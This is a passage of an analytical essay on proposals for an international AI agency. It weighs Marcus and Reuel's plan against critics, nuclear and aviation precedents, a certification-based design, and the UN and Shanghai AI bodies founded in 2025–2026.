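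Marcus did not keep to this limit. He told Senator Hirono that AutoGPT frightened him and that an outside agency should seek reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. AutoGPT was open-source software that did not come from one of the large companies. If a regulator has to examine programs like AutoGPT before release, small developers will have to do much more than register. If it doesn't, it will miss one of the article's own examples. A rule based on what a system can do would handle this better than one based on the number of users, but somebody would have to judge which abilities are dangerous, and that would give the regulator more discretion.

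### The power companies already have

When Senator Booker asked about the power of a few companies, Marcus was more alarmed than Altman. He saw a real risk of "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", where a few companies influence people's beliefs through their AI systems. He had said in his opening statement that those who choose the training data "will make the rules", and cited a study, then not yet peer reviewed, which found that opinionated language models change their users' views.

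This was a warning about companies, not a defence of the agency, but it is a fair reply to Koppl, who writes as if only governments and experts could have power over what people believe. Hall and Chesterman's 2026 argument for an agency is partly based on the same worry.

Koppl could answer that a company can't fine or imprison anyone, and that people who dislike one chatbot can use another. Marcus would probably reply that people don't switch when they haven't noticed the influence, since he told the senators that this manipulation is subtle. He has the stronger argument on that point. But his remedy was again transparency, including having scientists test how a system affects users' opinions. An agency could do that without ruling on whether those opinions are true.

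An agency that set common values for chatbots would be much more dangerous. Altman told Booker that society and "governments as a whole" should somehow set wide bounds for AI systems. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Coons had said that China insists on AI that reinforces the core values of the Chinese Communist Party. If governments that disagree so deeply about speech had to agree on one set of limits, they might choose limits so vague that each could interpret them as it liked. Thierer similarly argues that disputes over the meaning of "disinformation" would be even worse globally than they were in the United States.

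### From advice to control

A weaker agency would meet most of Thierer's objections, because a body that cannot delay a product or inspect a computer can do little to block innovation or spy on people. It would not meet Koppl's main objection. A censor can borrow experts' reputation even if the experts have no legal powers, so a misinformation detector from a laboratory like CERN would serve the purpose. Inspectors who only checked whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, by contrast, might never have to judge a political statement. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023. That agency would also have had a narrower subject. Taking misinformation out of the agency's remit would therefore protect speech better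 than weakening the agency's powers.

A laboratory could also become too powerful if nobody else were allowed to do the same work. Wright mentions a Financial Times article from April 2023 that suggested putting some kinds of AI research "in the hands of an intergovernmental organization". Marcus's CERN for AI would not have had that monopoly.

An advisory agency might not stay advisory, and Marcus's remarks suggest that he would have welcomed a more powerful one. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, he praised a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that included licensing, auditing and safety review before deployment. He wrote that in many ways it mirrored the agency he and Reuel had called for. The agency's stated purpose would not limit it to giving advice either. Marcus and Reuel wanted it to promote "safe, secure and peaceful" AI, and Project Syndicate's *AI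 Needs UN Oversight* uses almost the same words for a UN agency that would help decide which AI products may be sold.

However, states would have to consent before the agency gained formal powers. After its inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for example, the IAEA drew up a protocol in 1997 that gives them wider access, but only in countries that accept it. An AI agency's founding treaty could likewise require a new agreement for every new power.

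Informal influence is harder to limit, because courts, regulators and large customers can start treating an agency's advice as binding without anyone voting on it. Several bodies would help somewhat, since a second group of experts could contradict the first. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to develop this way, with multiple institutions and no single one in charge. But if there were several bodies, a government looking for an excuse to censor could choose whichever one's advice suited it.

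## Would states join, and would it work?

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Durbin said that even if Congress created a great American agency, it would have no say over what was "going to bombard us from outside the United States". He asked how a world body could get authority over everyone who works on AI, and no witness fully answered. According to Hendrix's transcript, Marcus said that the question was over his pay grade, that the politics were "obviously complicated", that a push for such a body might be inevitable, and that it would have to involve the whole world to work properly.

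Altman admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he thought the United States could set some international standards that other countries would need to go along with. He pointed to the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and US power over the companies. This leverage is real, because a company that can't buy the best chips will struggle to train a leading model. But a country that complies because the United States might cut off its chips has not joined a neutral agency in Marcus and Reuel's sense, and it has a good reason to start making its own.

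Senator Welch said the United States should first get rules "that work for us", and that he would be "much more confident" with an American agency than with international discussions. Altman thought the country could do both. Starting with a national agency makes some sense, since under the ICAO model a world body relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. But other governments could also write their own rules first, and by the time they meet, each may be unwilling to change rules that suit its own companies.

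### The nuclear and aviation comparisons

Marcus and Reuel conceded in The Economist that the risks of AI were very different from those of nuclear power and aviation, and partly unknown. Koppl, in a Reason Foundation article, called both comparisons "utterly spurious". He pointed out that the IAEA's members are governments, while the proposed agency would also include companies, universities and "society at large". The nuclear and aviation bodies have limited, measurable goals, and inspections make it hard for their members to hide a breach. Generative AI changes quickly, and scattered people use it for purposes that nobody can list in advance. Koppl asked who would sign an agreement about it, since the mass of users could not.

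AI users would not have to sign a treaty themselves. Governments signed the treaty that created ICAO on behalf of airline passengers, and then made rules for the airlines. Koppl's point about measurement is harder to answer. An inspector can count chips, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. This objection is therefore much stronger against rules on how people use AI than against rules on how companies train it.

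Durbin doubted the nuclear comparison because government had been involved in nuclear technology from the first day, at least in the United States. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a twelve-author report that Reuel co-wrote, was published four months after the Economist article and finds more serious differences. It notes that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have these weapons and share an interest in keeping them from everyone else. AI inspectors would have to start with the countries that lead in AI, which are rivals. The IAEA also refers violations to the Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political, so an AI inspector might find a violation and see nothing happen.

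Aviation is a closer match, although people disagree about why ICAO works. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, credits a modest rule in ICAO's founding treaty that requires states to notify the organisation when they depart from a standard. In its view, states comply because their peers can see what they do. Trager and colleagues put more weight on exclusion. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies.

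Publicity and exclusion probably both matter in aviation, but an AI agency might have to rely on only one. If publicity is enough, a government could give up little by joining, because it could admit where its rules differ instead of changing them. If compliance depends mostly on exclusion, the agency needs countries with large markets that are willing to turn products away. Trager and colleagues also report that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, so ICAO can explain only part of the decline.

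### What inspectors could check

Thierer doubts that states would keep their promises. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began developing them in secret on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq ignored it too. But Thierer also says that the convention had no real enforcement mechanism, so the example is a better argument against treaties without inspectors than against inspection. His claim that many nations "would never agree" is about bans and pauses on AI development, which would require much more of them than a safety standard for large releases.

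He has a stronger point when he says that computer code is harder to control than uranium. Trager and colleagues accept much of this and would concentrate on hardware. AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, and they think computing power may be the easiest to control internationally, partly because two countries can't possess the same chip. Training a leading model also takes far more chips than running one, so regulators have their best chance to control AI before and during training. They suggest exploring a registry of AI chips, each with its own identifier, and say that regulators could check whether a company had trained a model on the hardware it declared. A large release is even easier to notice, because the company wants customers to know about it.

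Inspection becomes much less useful once a model exists. The model is a set of files that people can copy, and Trager and colleagues expect that a determined state could steal it. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a computing threshold that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. To keep the threshold up to date, regulators need to know how efficient the newest methods are, which companies and governments may not want to reveal. An agency might therefore be able to monitor the few leading companies for some years but not stop the abilities of older models from spreading.

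### Certifying countries

Reuel and her co-authors have proposed the most detailed answer to Durbin that either of the agency's original proposers has helped write. Their design covers only civilian AI because, they argue, private companies lead the field and military arms control is slow and often fails. Two of the authors worked for Microsoft, which has also published a volume with chapters on ICAO, CERN and the IAEA as models for governing AI.

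An international body would first write minimum standards with national regulators, companies and academics. Member countries would then put these into national law. In one version, countries would require a licence to develop any model that takes more than about 10²⁴ computing operations to train, to run a company that trains on a large scale, or to operate a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers training the most advanced models.

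The body would then audit countries, checking whether each had adopted the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them, and would certify those that passed. It would inspect companies only where a government asked it to, for instance because the country was too small or poor to run a capable regulator. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible as one from the company.

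Trade rules would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If a government declined to license its AI developers, they could still sell at home, but a local carmaker that used their software might lose its export markets and would probably complain to the government.

In the strictest version, a country would have to adopt the trade rules before it could be certified. Governments usually have to muster the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather another government did it. Under these rules, the punishment would be automatic, and avoiding it would take political effort.

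This answers Durbin's question about authority quite well, because nobody has to give a world body power over companies. The body judges a country's regulation, and other governments act on that judgment under their own laws. Trager and colleagues say the arrangement does not need special treaty powers, and suggest that the body could be an independent non-profit organisation, as Marcus and Reuel had wanted.

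The design works less well for AI from abroad. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, since customs officers can stop a car at a port but not a chatbot on a foreign website. Fairness is also difficult. Trager and colleagues would consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because these countries may otherwise refuse to take part. Other countries would probably have less say.

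A leading country might also stay out to protect its secrets. Under the certification design, each country's regulator would deal with its own companies, so most technical secrets would never reach the international staff, but some safety standards would still depend on knowledge of the newest methods. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it began to use material from national intelligence services, and it limited access to a few staff and punished leaks. Allison Carnegie of Columbia University, a co-author of the certification proposal, has studied this with Austin Carson and argues that such protections led states to share more. Trager and colleagues still expect the leading AI states to keep some things secret.

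Trager and colleagues take encouragement from the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' measures against money laundering. By its count, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that ratings can change laws, but weaker evidence that they reduce crime because, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure money laundering well.

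The bigger problem is that exclusion works best against a country that depends on its customers more than they depend on it. If the United States refused certification, other countries could punish it only by giving up American AI. Trager and colleagues warn that even after a successful start, if a few key markets left, others could follow. A government could also put a project under military control, where the civilian rules would not apply.

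### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment reported in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had already faded. It expected a "regime complex" of overlapping bodies instead, like the one that has developed for climate change. One body might assess the science while another dealt with military uses. Some bodies could include every country, and others only a few like-minded ones. Some of this work could begin without a treaty, which would be impossible to negotiate soon for many AI issues.

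The main attraction of separate bodies is that a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. The United States and China might agree on keeping AI from helping terrorists make a biological weapon while disagreeing completely about what a chatbot may say about politics. A single agency responsible for both could stall over political speech and achieve nothing on biological weapons.

The Carnegie Endowment also describes two drawbacks of having several bodies. They may leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and a government that dislikes one can turn to another or set up a rival. Several bodies with conflicting standards would also bring back part of the expense that Marcus wanted common rules to remove. He does not seem to have responded to the case for several bodies.

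### The UN bodies and the Shanghai organisation

By late 2026 there were several international bodies on AI, including two that the UN General Assembly had created in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The dialogue is open to every UN member, so it is as global as Marcus and Reuel wanted. The panel gives scientists a formal role, as Marcus wanted, and has a better claim to neutrality than a body led by one country.

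Neither body has any power over a company or a state. Chatham House, a London think-tank on international affairs, argues that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. Because the UN works by consensus, it tends to settle for whatever its most reluctant member will accept. The two bodies assess and discuss, while even the mildest version of Marcus and Reuel's agency would also have built tools for auditing AI systems and measuring misinformation.

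On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the other new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), 12 of the founders are Asian countries and 10 are African. The rest include Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing.

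Like the agency proposed in 2023, the World AI Cooperation Organization is an international body devoted entirely to AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as independent and intergovernmental. Its aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" is nearly the same as Marcus and Reuel's goal of "safe, secure and peaceful" AI. But they also wanted companies, universities and non-profits to have a part in the agency, and the founding members in Shanghai are all states. These states make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership and do not include the United States.

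The organisation's neutrality is doubtful, since China proposed it, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI. Marcus's plan had a similar weakness. He told Durbin he would like the United States to take the lead, and officials in Beijing could fairly have questioned the neutrality of that arrangement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, although the organisation sits outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

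Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no inspections, licences or penalties in its accounts of the agreement. On that evidence, the organisation is weaker than the ICAO model and much weaker than the IAEA. It may have attracted members partly for that reason and partly because China has something to offer them. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Chatham House observes that many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about strict rules for it. Marcus and Reuel's article dwelt on risks and offered these countries little. Trager and colleagues offered them more, because they also wanted an international body to share safe AI technology.

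### The United States and China

Any agency with real powers would need at least one of the two leading AI countries to join, and probably both. Chatham House, writing before the Shanghai signing, thought neither would accept enforceable terms. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. At the time it preferred to shield them from any regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

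According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification terms that would give outsiders access to its companies' training processes and confidential model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them. The certification design partly meets this objection, because the international auditors would examine China's regulator and never need to see the weights. The United States would then have to trust a regulator that answers to the Chinese government, and China would have to trust an American one.

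What would change the American position is less clear. Durbin's worry about AI from abroad could be a reason to join, and it would become more pressing if foreign models caught up with American ones or caused serious harm in the United States. Chatham House similarly expects that lasting governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. The history of aviation gives a little more reason for hope. Trager and colleagues recount that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. But those governments wanted much the same thing, and talks usually take far longer when interests diverge.

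Some of the demand for international action now comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, and many of them might have to work more slowly if the government agreed, so their request deserves some weight. But they asked for tools that an agency could use, not for an agency itself, and they could not commit their employers or a government. President Trump acted two months later through the voluntary accord with six American companies, and no other government took part.
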